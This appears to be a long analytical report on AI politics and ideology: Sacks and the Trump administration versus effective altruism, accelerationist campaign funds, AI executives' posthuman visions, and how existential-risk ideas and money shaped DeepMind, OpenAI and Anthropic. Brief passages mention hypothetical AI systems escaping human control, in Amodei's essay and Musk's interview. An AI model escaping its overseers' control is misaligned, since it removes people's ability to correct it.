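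### Sacks and Anthropic

Sacks, a venture capitalist and Donald Trump's former AI "czar", focuses on Anthropic. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened legislators into passing rules that would hurt its competitors. A month later, according to Fortune (2025), he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires such as Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz.

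Amodei answered the first charge by pointing to a California safety law that Anthropic had supported. Its main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they can hardly have been meant to crush start-ups. They could still raise costs for Anthropic's large rivals, but they raise Anthropic's costs too.

As the second charge says, Moskovitz and Tuna have paid for a great deal of AI safety work, and it is reasonable to ask how their grants have affected public debate. But they publish most of those grants, which would be unusual if they were running a plot, and Bankman-Fried had already been bankrupt for three years. Sacks's theory also doesn't explain why so many people agree with the supposed plotters. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, September 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans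 said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Grants may have helped to spread that opinion, but Americans could also have formed it by watching what AI systems do.

Sacks sometimes combines the two accusations. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) reports his claim that AI companies which talk about safety want rules that disadvantage competitors, and that the final aim is "Global AI Governance", a power grab by bureaucrats and "globalist institutions". A company that wanted only to beat its rivals would have little reason to hand power to a global bureaucracy, so evidence for one motive is not evidence for the other. Sacks has also attacked Humans First, a campaign group for AI safety, as a front for effective altruists who want to turn conservatives against the AI industry. One member, an effective altruist and a conservative, was angry at the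 description.

### Campaign money and the Pentagon's post

Accelerationist investors also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state-by-state regulation of AI, started in 2025 with about $100 million. Its backers include Andreessen's venture capital firm, the investor Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*. By April 2026 it had reported $140 million in contributions and commitments, of which $51 million was available to spend.

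The fund's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, who had written a bill requiring safety standards for AI. A Semafor reporter judged in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the attack had helped Bores, who until then was not close to being the front-runner. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. So by the November 2026 elections, the two sides had organisations paying to elect opposing candidates.

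Accelerationists had already gained influence in Washington. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) described their argument that if superintelligence is inevitable, the United States should build it before China does. The article traced the Trump administration's approach to AI to Andreessen's manifesto.

The Trump administration began openly campaigning against effective altruism in mid-September 2026, after Amodei's remarks about the need to "pace" AI development sent technology shares down. Trump denounced a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Then an X account linked to the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist. Scribner's (2026) Axios article, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, gives the caption as "Americanism, not effective altruism", the better-supported wording, which Forlini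 and Futrelle also give. Mathur gives it as "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country" and dates the post to 16 September, a day after Scribner reported it.

Emil Michael, the Defense Department's under secretary for research, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had mocked "defective altruism" earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions. In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) found that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported an effort to make Amodei the face of "doomerism".

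Scribner notes that neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has identified as an effective altruist, though Time found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), Peter Singer objects that the officials misunderstand the movement itself, and points out that GiveWell alone has directed $1.4 billion to charities that it expects to save more than 340,000 lives. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks effective altruism consists of fear of AI, but it doesn't address the officials' real complaint, which is about regulation.

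### What Andreessen and Yudkowsky agree on

Yudkowsky clearly holds all four of the assumptions that Brennan thinks he shares with Andreessen.

Andreessen clearly agrees that AI will do much to determine the future, and his manifesto shares a version of the hope of settling space, although the settlers he mentions are people. It is less certain that he thinks human minds are not unique, or that he expects the future to become very strange soon. He believes that machines can be highly intelligent but denies that they have aims of their own, and Yudkowsky thinks it is those aims that make them dangerous. Andreessen also promises enormous progress, but he often describes AI as a tool that will make workers more productive and leave them in their jobs, which would make the future prosperous more than strange.

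Their disagreements are much easier to document.

| | Andreessen | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Would a very capable AI have aims of its own? | No, people would control it | Yes, and nobody knows how to choose them |
| Chance that AI kills everyone | Very low | Very high, if developers use anything like present methods |
| Regulation | Let companies build as fast as they can, and use existing laws against misuse | Ban large training runs everywhere, indefinitely |
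| Who should decide? | Companies and their customers | Governments, by treaty, with force as a last resort |
| China | The United States must win | Both countries must stop |

The lower rows partly depend on the upper ones. Someone convinced that AI is a controllable tool has no reason to want a treaty against it. But Andreessen's distrust of regulation goes well beyond AI, as his list of enemies shows, so he might not change his policy even if he revised his estimate of the danger.

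### A family quarrel or two movements?

Torres replies that the two sides want much the same future and disagree mainly about the odds of catastrophe. In a December 2023 essay, Torres called effective accelerationism an extension of the TESCREAL movement, and history gives this some support. The Extropians resisted attempts to restrain technology long before Andreessen did. Their founder, Max More, proposed a "proactionary principle" to replace the precautionary principle, which Andreessen lists among his enemies.

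Others make the same claim more loosely. *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy* (Johnson, 2026) describes optimists and doomers as one religious movement awaiting a "Machine God". Mathur sees a mutual understanding between the camps and considers nearly all of their powerful members right-of-centre Americans. His claim about their politics is doubtful, because 70% of effective altruists in a 2024 survey cited by Forlini leaned left.

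Hostility between the investors and the researchers doesn't by itself refute Torres, since Trotskyists and Stalinists murdered one another and were all communists. But a shared premise doesn't make a movement. On 18 September 2026, in the same week as the Pentagon's post, Torres's *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and effective altruism a dangerous cult. Michael had also called the ideology dangerous, yet Torres and the Pentagon are not one movement, because they want opposite things to happen to AI.

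A better test is what would make someone change sides. Two people might agree that human extinction and a permanent world tyranny would be equally complete disasters. One thinks that building superintelligence soon has a 90% chance of causing extinction and that a treaty against it has a 10% chance of leading to tyranny, so she supports the treaty. The other puts those chances at 5% and 30%, and wants to build. Their disagreement is within one movement, because each would support the other's policy if they swapped estimates.

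Yudkowsky passes this test. When he founded his institute in 2000, he wanted to build superintelligence as quickly as possible, but he changed his mind when he came to think it would probably be lethal. His hopes for the distant future changed much less. Thiel may pass too, since he takes both disasters seriously and fears tyranny more. Torres's description seems right for these two men.

The test gives a different result for Verdon. If he would welcome AI successors that replaced humanity and used more and more energy, he could accept Yudkowsky's forecast in full and still want to build them. Yudkowsky wouldn't object to every kind of successor, but he thinks the AI that people are on course to build would destroy everything worth having. Their dispute would then be about what counts as a good outcome, and better estimates of the risk couldn't settle it.

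Sacks hardly belongs in the TESCREAL family. In August 2025 he argued that "doomer" forecasts of a rapid take-off to superintelligence had already failed, and that competing companies were producing useful systems of similar ability. He argues for speed on the grounds of economic growth and rivalry with China, and neither reason depends on believing in the Singularity. Trump hardly belongs either. In September 2026 he told Nvidia's chief executive that "the robots will not be taking over".

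A movement also differs from a worldview in being organised. Its members raise money together, recruit for the same projects and would recognise the same result as a victory. By this standard, there was arguably one movement when Thiel was funding Yudkowsky's institute. The two sides have since acquired separate funds, candidates and lobbyists, and a victory for either, whether a worldwide ban or an unregulated race, would be a disaster for the other. A historian of ideas can reasonably discuss Andreessen and Yudkowsky together, but a legislator voting on a safety bill would be badly misled if told they were allies.

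Many of the researchers under attack don't come from the same intellectual tradition as the accelerationists. Gebru accepts this about Hinton and Bengio. When Sacks calls such people part of a doomer complex, or a critic of Silicon Valley calls them the accelerationists' estranged relatives, the accuser needs to show what they share with Yudkowsky beyond the belief that AI might kill people.

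## What future do the heads of AI companies say they are building?

Altman, Amodei, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, employ people to build superintelligence, while Andreessen and Thiel argue about it. These men talk about what they predict, whether they want a posthuman future, and why they are building AI now, and critics often treat the three as one. Torres's posthuman test depends only on whether they want a posthuman future. Someone who hopes to live for centuries may still be building AI mainly because a rival is building it.

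### Altman and the merge

Altman stated a posthuman hope most clearly in "The Merge", a December 2017 essay written when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product to sell. He predicted that unless humanity destroys itself first, it will develop superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and links between brains and machines. Humans would then be the first species to design its own descendants. Humans could serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away, or merge with the machines. (A bootloader is the program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", because he thought two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict.

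That is a wish as well as a prediction, and it probably passes Torres's test. But Altman's idea of merging is broad enough to include both electrodes in the brain and close friendship with a chatbot, which would not make anyone a new species. He thought phones and social media had already begun the process.

His 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" is tamer. He writes that the take-off towards superintelligence has begun and that intelligence and energy will become hugely abundant in the 2030s. He suggests that space colonisation might begin a year after a breakthrough in physics. He thinks some people will probably "plug in" to computers, but that many will live much as they do now, and that people will still love their families and swim in lakes. The softer tone doesn't prove that his hopes had changed, because by then OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users to reassure. He also co-founded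 Merge Labs, which works on brain-computer interfaces and received investment from OpenAI in January 2026.

Altman's other investments are weaker evidence that he wants a posthuman future than critics suggest. He put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten healthy years to human life, but many people would like that without wanting to be posthuman. His place on the waiting list of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, is better evidence of his beliefs, even though it cost only a refundable $10,000. He told MIT Technology Review in 2018 that he assumed his brain would be uploaded.

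Torres counts Altman as a longtermist mainly because Altman said that "galaxies are indeed at risk". Truthdig prints only those five words, and Torres supplies the rest of the thought, that this is why building a safe AGI is important. The remark shows that Altman thinks about AI on a cosmic scale, but not that he ranks the far future above the present, as strong longtermists do. He has also expressed doubts about longtermism's "branding", but he could dislike the label and still accept the idea. In 2023 he called effective altruism an "incredibly flawed movement", so he probably isn't a member, though he could still be a longtermist.

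Altman gives several reasons for building AGI now, none of which depends on wanting to change human beings. In "Planning for AGI and beyond" (2023), he argued that the benefits are too great for society to give up forever, and that society will adjust better if the technology arrives gradually. He also thought an early start might be safer because developers would have less spare computing power for a sudden leap. In a Washington Post article of July 2024, he added that a coalition led by the United States must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, especially China's.

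### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) is mostly about medicine, poverty and democracy. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. He expects that, once it exists, biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. It might prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. He reasons that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century, so another century's worth of progress might double it again.

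He also hopes for "biological freedom", which would let people control their weight, appearance and reproduction. This is transhumanism in the broad sense, but it is less clear that he wants a new species. He calls mind uploading almost certainly possible in principle, but thinks practical obstacles probably put it outside the 5-to-10-year window, a more cautious forecast than the one Torres attributes to him. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), he writes that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, but that they carry risks he finds "disquieting".

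The second essay is about surviving the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought might be only one or two years away. He discusses systems that escape control, terrorists with biological weapons, dictators who use AI to stay in power, and mass unemployment. He is building powerful AI anyway because he thinks the method is simple enough for others to follow. If one company stopped, he argues, others would do the same work nearly as fast, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian states would continue. He wants to keep advanced chips from China so that democracies have time to make the technology safe.

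Amodei openly acknowledges the profit motive. He calls AI a "glittering prize" worth trillions of dollars a year and says this makes it very hard to restrain. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which makes personal greed a less likely explanation of what they do, but the company still has to pay for its computers.

He also has a personal reason for building AI. His father died of an illness that became far more treatable a few years later, and he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that this is why he gets angry when people call him a doomer. Wanting other people's fathers to live is very far from Cosmism.

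### How Anthropic's founders describe effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders have been much less open about effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was not an expert on it, did not "identify with that terminology", and had the impression that the term was a bit outdated. Her answer may be literally true, but it leaves out that her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Dario Amodei was an early signatory of Giving What We Can's pledge to donate at least a tenth of one's income.

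AI companies had good reason to avoid the effective altruist label after Bankman-Fried's arrest, and more once the Trump administration started campaigning against it, so their denials are weak evidence of what the founders believe. Nor are ties to effective altruism strong evidence that a founder wants a posthuman future, since someone can sign a giving pledge to help prevent malaria.

Amodei's early reading is more telling. Torres quotes a New York Times profile in which Amodei enthused to a friend one night at Princeton in 2007 about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and said that AI could surpass the human brain within their lifetimes. Anthropic was founded about 14 years later, so he can't have adopted the idea to sell its products. His remark is still a prediction, however. Torres read the same book at about the same time and was at first "mortified" by it.

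### Hassabis on abundance and space

Hassabis describes the most cosmic future of the four. In a 2025 interview with Wired, he predicted an era of "radical abundance" if all goes well, in which AGI helps to cure terrible diseases, lengthen healthy lives and find new sources of energy. People would then "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", which he thought would begin in 2030. On *60 Minutes* that April, he said the end of disease might be within reach in a decade or so.

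Hassabis shares the hope of settling space, since he presents it as good. But he probably doesn't share the hope of replacing humans, because he called the result an era of "maximum human flourishing" and the travellers in his account are people. Torres might reply that nobody can colonise a galaxy in a human body. That is a reasonable guess about biology, but it isn't evidence of what Hassabis wants.

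Demis Hassabis usually says he is building AI to advance science. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which used to take researchers months or years of laboratory work, and it won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He told the Guardian in 2025 that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and researchers might have cured cancer first. He may have started out of curiosity, but he attributes much of the present hurry to competition.

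AlphaFold also complicates the medical argument for AGI. It does one defined task, and developers can check its answers against real proteins, so it is the kind of system that Gebru and Torres want researchers to build instead of AGI. In "Machines of Loving Grace", however, Amodei argues that analysing data is only a small part of biology, and that a general system could act as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs laboratory work and invents new methods. Curing disease is a reason to build something close to AGI if he is right, but not if narrow tools can do most of the job.

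### Musk's bootloader

Musk has used the word "bootloader" for more than a decade, and his attitude to the idea has changed. He wrote on 3 August 2014, according to Arena's *The Silicon Man*, that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was unfortunately increasingly probable. On 2 April 2025 he wrote that it "increasingly appears" to be true, without saying that he hoped otherwise or that it was unfortunate.

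The newsletter Oligarch Watch, in *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, read the 2025 post as nearly saying that humanity's purpose is to produce the AI that supplants it. The post is a forecast and doesn't mention a purpose. It expresses no regret, which is notable but weak evidence for such a large claim.

In October 2026 Musk suggested that serving as a bootloader for machine intelligence could be a success for humanity if it meant spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026). He continued to warn about AI's dangers. Still, this gave critics better evidence than his earlier remarks, because calling the outcome a success comes much closer to wishing for a posthuman future. The idea also suits his business, because he plans to put data centres in orbit.

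A bootloader stops running once it has done its job, so it matters whether the future Musk would count as success includes any people. An interviewer for Tablet magazine's podcast raised this on 1 December, asking him whether the bootloader idea was a tragedy or a law of nature. In Huxiu's Chinese translation of the interview (2026), Musk expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but says that people should not step aside because of this. He argues that humans should remain as a safety backstop because they have shown that they can cope with conditions on Earth, while nobody knows yet how robust digital intelligence is.

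This is an odd defence of humanity, since a backstop is useful only while the main system might fail. But the future Musk likes best is the Culture of Iain Banks's novels, with its benevolent AIs. He also recalled that Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for insisting that humans must survive, and he still took the humans' side. The October remark therefore shouldn't be read as a wish for people to disappear.

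Musk's favourite phrase, "the light of consciousness", also leaves open whose consciousness he means. In a speech about his planned chip factory, transcribed in *Elon Musk announces Terafab*, he gave his motive as "extending the light of consciousness to the stars". In the Tablet interview, he said that all his companies serve to expand the region of space and time that consciousness can reach. Huxiu's translation has "human consciousness", while a report by the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) has only "consciousness". If Musk means human consciousness, AI is a tool for people, but if he means consciousness of any kind, a galaxy populated only by conscious machines would meet his goal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, found that Musk seemed satisfied with the broader meaning in another interview, provided that the AIs were conscious and intelligent.

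Musk has been clearer about changing human beings. In a 2018 interview he said that people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI (Axios, *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*). Like Altman, he recommended this partly as self-defence. In January 2026 he described ageing as a program that could be changed so that people live longer (Fortune, 2026). Truthdig also quotes him as saying that what matters is "maximizing cumulative civilizational net happiness over time". This is close to total utilitarianism, and it counts against the view that he cares only about consciousness and unanswered questions.

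Musk gives more ordinary reasons for building AI. He told his biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026 that the danger to humanity remains but that no individual can stop the race, according to another Huxiu translation (2026). He could watch or take part, and taking part seemed more meaningful and might let him steer. That is hard to reconcile with his doubt, in the same interview, that people can stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. He expected it to observe them as we observe chimpanzees in a nature reserve. His proposed solution is to give AI the right character early, above all a love of truth and enough curiosity to find humanity worth keeping.

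Musk also gave Isaacson a fiscal reason. He argued that interest on the US federal debt exceeds the defence budget and politicians won't cut spending, so only AI and robots can raise output enough to fix the problem. Some of his interest is curiosity. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reported that he would still want to be there to see it if AI turned out badly. That is honest, but no longtermist philosopher would accept curiosity as a reason to put everyone else at risk.

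### Who fits the description?

| | What he predicts | Does he want posthumans? | Why build AI now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Superintelligence soon; some people connect their brains to computers | Yes in 2017; milder since | Abundance, gradual adjustment, staying ahead of China |
| Amodei | Up to a century of medical progress in a decade; uploading probably later | Wants much longer lives; uneasy about uploads | Disease and poverty; others would build it anyway |
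| Hassabis | Abundance and the start of space settlement from about 2030 | Speaks of human flourishing | Science, medicine, competition |
| Musk | Machine intelligence exceeds ours by a factor of millions or more | Wants people to merge with AI and also to survive | Nobody can stop the race; economic growth |

Altman fits Torres's description best, because he has called a merge with machines the best outcome and has funded efforts to achieve it. Musk fits it less consistently. His October remark meets the posthuman test, but his December interview makes the fit less clear. Merging with AI would still change people a good deal, even if they survived.

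Amodei wants people to live long lives, as transhumanists do, but nothing he has published clearly goes further than that. Hassabis shares the TESCREAL hopes for abundance and expansion into the galaxies, and the case for calling him a TESCREAList depends mainly on what one thinks those hopes imply.

The Culture novels show how hard it is to draw this line. *Elon's Endgame* (Stewartson, 2026), an essay very hostile to Musk, lists Amodei, Hassabis and Musk among the technology leaders who have recommended them, and Amodei ends "Machines of Loving Grace" by discussing one of the novels. The citizens of Banks's Culture live for centuries, change sex at will and have glands that release drugs on demand. Anyone who seriously wants that society wants people to become something rather different, but a recommendation may mean only that someone enjoyed the books.

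### Can public statements reveal a motive?

A chief executive's essay has to please investors, recruits, customers and regulators, so it isn't a reliable record of private beliefs. Amodei writes that he avoids a "sci-fi" tone, with uploaded minds and space exploration, partly because it makes readers take the claims less seriously. His silence about space is therefore poor evidence that he has no hopes for it, and no evidence that he does. If a critic counts both an executive's statements and his silences as signs of a belief, nothing the executive writes could show that he doesn't hold it.

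Amodei's enthusiasm for Kurzweil, Musk's 2014 post and Altman's essay on merging are harder to dismiss as advertising than later statements, because they date from before any of the three men had a chatbot to sell. But they don't show that the same ideas determine what the companies do today, since the companies have several other reasons to build AI. If profit, medicine and rivalry with China would each be enough to keep a company building, it would continue even if its founder had no posthuman hopes.

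Companies' business decisions can help to separate these reasons. In 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies under Chinese majority ownership, and one of its executives told the Financial Times that this would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Its willingness to lose that revenue suggests that Amodei means what he writes about China. OpenAI began to put advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026, and the need for revenue explains that decision more easily than a desire to merge with machines does.

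A decision that separates the wish for a posthuman future from other motives is harder to find. Suppose engineers could build an AI that cured diseases, earned a fortune and kept the United States ahead of China, but could never surpass people or merge with them. A company head who stopped there would show that health, money and national advantage had been reason enough. Altman's 2017 essay suggests that he would want to go on. Amodei and Hassabis have said too little about what they would want after diseases were cured for anyone to be sure whether they would stop.

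## Did existential-risk ideas and money help start the AI companies?

Torres made the causal claim in its strongest form in November 2026, writing that every major AI company in the race to superintelligence "directly emerged" from the TESCREAL movement. Torres added that the founders wanted a techno-utopia, not profit, and that profit became a significant motive only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In a 2023 Truthdig article, Torres had made the much weaker claim that the founding of companies like OpenAI and DeepMind was "partly the result of longtermists".

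The founders' private emails, their sworn testimony and the records of who paid them are better evidence on this question than their public essays. They wrote many of the emails before they had anything to sell.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had ties to the movements Torres describes. Reading Kurzweil around 2000 helped convince him that human-level AI was only decades away. He worked for Goertzel, the author of the Cosmist manifesto, and suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to him. He called his 2008 doctoral thesis "Machine Super Intelligence", and in 2011 he told LessWrong readers that AI was his number one risk for the century.

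Hassabis came to AI through chess, video games and a doctorate in neuroscience. Nando de Freitas, who used to report to him, denied that DeepMind had any sinister purpose. "We were simply scientists, figuring out intelligence," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show* (2024). De Freitas joined after Google bought the company, so he knows more about its culture than its founding.

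DeepMind's first money came through Yudkowsky's circle. In August 2010 Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran with Thiel's support. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, and Hassabis got his attention by talking about chess. Thiel's venture firm put up £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Tallinn also invested. Hassabis has said that he needed someone crazy enough to fund an AGI company. At the Truthdig event, Gebru similarly recalled that people who talked about superintelligence were then "fringe" and that many in the field laughed at Musk's warnings.

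Torres's account of DeepMind's origins is largely right, but it is less convincing about profit. DeepMind had venture investors from the beginning, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Thiel may have both believed in the Singularity and expected a return.

Hassabis might also have found an ordinary investor if he had waited. In December 2012 Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid against one another for a three-person company that Hinton had set up with two of his students. Google won with a bid of $44 million. By then large companies clearly wanted neural-network researchers, whatever they thought about the Singularity.

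### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Musk and Altman knew the existential-risk literature before they co-founded OpenAI. Musk had invested in DeepMind and tried to stop Google from buying it. Within weeks of the publication of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in July 2014, he was recommending it and warning that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject, in a blog post that described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thanked Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the head of Yudkowsky's institute, for reading drafts of the post.

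On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether his start-up incubator, Y Combinator, should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Tech Emails, an archive of exhibits from Musk's lawsuit, also quotes Altman's June proposal to build the first general AI and "use it for individual empowerment". He wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement" and suggested Moskovitz for a five-person governing board.

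Musk gave a more dramatic account at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, which began in Oakland in April 2026. He had sued them in 2024 for abandoning the nonprofit mission he had paid for. He testified that Larry Page made the "speciesist" remark during an argument about whether AI might wipe out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk traced the story of OpenAI to that insult.

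The quarrel probably mattered less than that. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates it to 2013, while the New York Times has placed it at a party in July 2015, by which time Altman had already proposed the project. The two men may have argued more than once. A commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* guesses that without Page, Musk would have found some other fault with his competitors, because people like him and Altman want to do the most important thing in the world and believe they can do it better than anyone else. Ambition of that kind would be a motive separate from both ideology and profit.

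The emails give much better evidence of a fear of Google. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told him that the other founders also worried that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google had been by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. The Inquirer (2026) reported from the trial evidence that Musk and Altman decided to build AI more safely than profit-driven companies such as Google and Facebook would.

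The founding emails contain very little about posthumans, uploaded minds or galaxies. Altman's later essay on merging with machines shows that he had such hopes, but he didn't need them to persuade Musk. Torres can reply that fear of a badly aligned superintelligence is half of the TESCREAL worldview, and Bostrom's book did a lot to spread that fear. But people can share that fear, or object to one company controlling AGI, without wanting a cosmic utopia. The emails are therefore much stronger evidence that existential-risk ideas helped to start OpenAI than that its founders set out to realise a posthuman future.

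### When did money become a motive?

OpenAI's first researchers mostly gave up money to work there, so greed probably doesn't explain why they joined. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that members of the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus some Y Combinator stock, while one of them had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. But Altman's first email had proposed "startup-like compensation" because he expected to need it to attract good people.

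By 2017, OpenAI's founders, including Musk, had decided they needed a for-profit company to attract talent and raise enough capital, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk wanted to control the company, but the others refused. He left the board in 2018, having donated $38 million. In one email to OpenAI, he wrote that it "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, Fortune reported in 2024.

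Brockman also had his own finances in mind. In September 2017 he wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", which Fortune (2026) called part of the most damaging evidence against OpenAI. He testified that his stake was now worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). The note shows that at least one founder was thinking about a personal fortune long before OpenAI had a popular product, so Torres dates the arrival of the profit motive too late. It doesn't show that Brockman joined OpenAI for the money, because it was about how to escape from Musk.

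The trial did not establish anyone's motives. Musk argued that the only way to prevent AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people who wanted to profit from it, then acknowledged that his company xAI is for-profit (Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026)). Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise what OpenAI needed, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). In May 2026 the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge said she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot (Fortune (2026)). The jurors ruled only on the time limit, not on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk has said he will appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

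Effective altruists' money reached OpenAI in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million over three years and Karnofsky joined its board. The grant was somewhat less than a quarter of the donations OpenAI reported. Open Philanthropy said it hoped above all to influence how OpenAI approached safety. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei, by then an OpenAI employee, was one of its technical advisers, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. The grant deserves the criticism some effective altruists have since made of it, because it helped a company that went on to speed up the AI race. But it came 15 months after OpenAI began, so it can't explain why anyone started the company. Two years after the grant, Microsoft invested more than 30 times as much.

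### Anthropic

Anthropic fits Torres's account of origins best. Before OpenAI trained GPT-3, Amodei's safety team there worried that the model might turn out to be AGI, and delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by months, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in The Information. Amodei had also long feared that Altman would end up controlling the most powerful AI systems. According to 凤凰网's *硅谷万亿AI帝国CEO，竟是双面“末日教主”！* (2026), the founding team believed Altman's rush to commercialise was driving humanity towards a cliff. Amodei left, and started Anthropic with his sister Daniela four weeks later (Estadão's *Quem é Dario Amodei, o CEO da Anthropic*).

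Nearly all of Anthropic's early money came from people in or near effective altruism. Tallinn led the first round of investment in 2021, which raised $124 million and included Moskovitz. Bankman-Fried led the second in April 2022, which raised $580 million. About $500 million of that came from his companies, roughly 71% of the $704 million raised across both rounds. Gebru was right to say that Anthropic had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruism, although these were investments, not gifts. Much of Bankman-Fried's money turned out to belong to FTX's customers, and the bankrupt company's administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay them.

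Anthropic would probably have found other investors without these ones, since Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt joined the first round and Google invested about $300 million within a year of the second. But in early 2022 few ordinary investors would have given half a billion dollars to a company with no product. Without Bankman-Fried's money, Anthropic might have trained its models later or given up its independence sooner.

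The founders had also helped create the danger they were leaving OpenAI to address. In January 2020 a team that included Amodei and Jared Kaplan, another Anthropic co-founder, published a paper showing that language models improve predictably with more computing power, data and parameters. Any company with enough money could then use the result to build a better system. Amodei's group tested the idea by building GPT-3. The founders took existential risk very seriously, and their technical work probably contributed more to the race than any philosopher's paper did.

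### Altman's thanks to Yudkowsky

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

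The remark was partly a tease, since Yudkowsky was by then begging people like Altman to stop. But the introduction to Thiel supports what Altman said about DeepMind, and the 2015 blog post shows that Yudkowsky's colleagues were advising Altman before OpenAI existed. "More than anyone else" is surely an exaggeration, since Hinton and the engineers who made fast chips have a better claim.

Yudkowsky has written that nothing else Musk has done can make up for the damage OpenAI's launch did to humanity's chances of survival. Others in the field objected at the time. Six days after the launch, Scott Alexander argued on his blog that publishing AI research openly could help a careless developer build something lethal. Musk forwarded the post to the other founders. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful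 for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk agreed.

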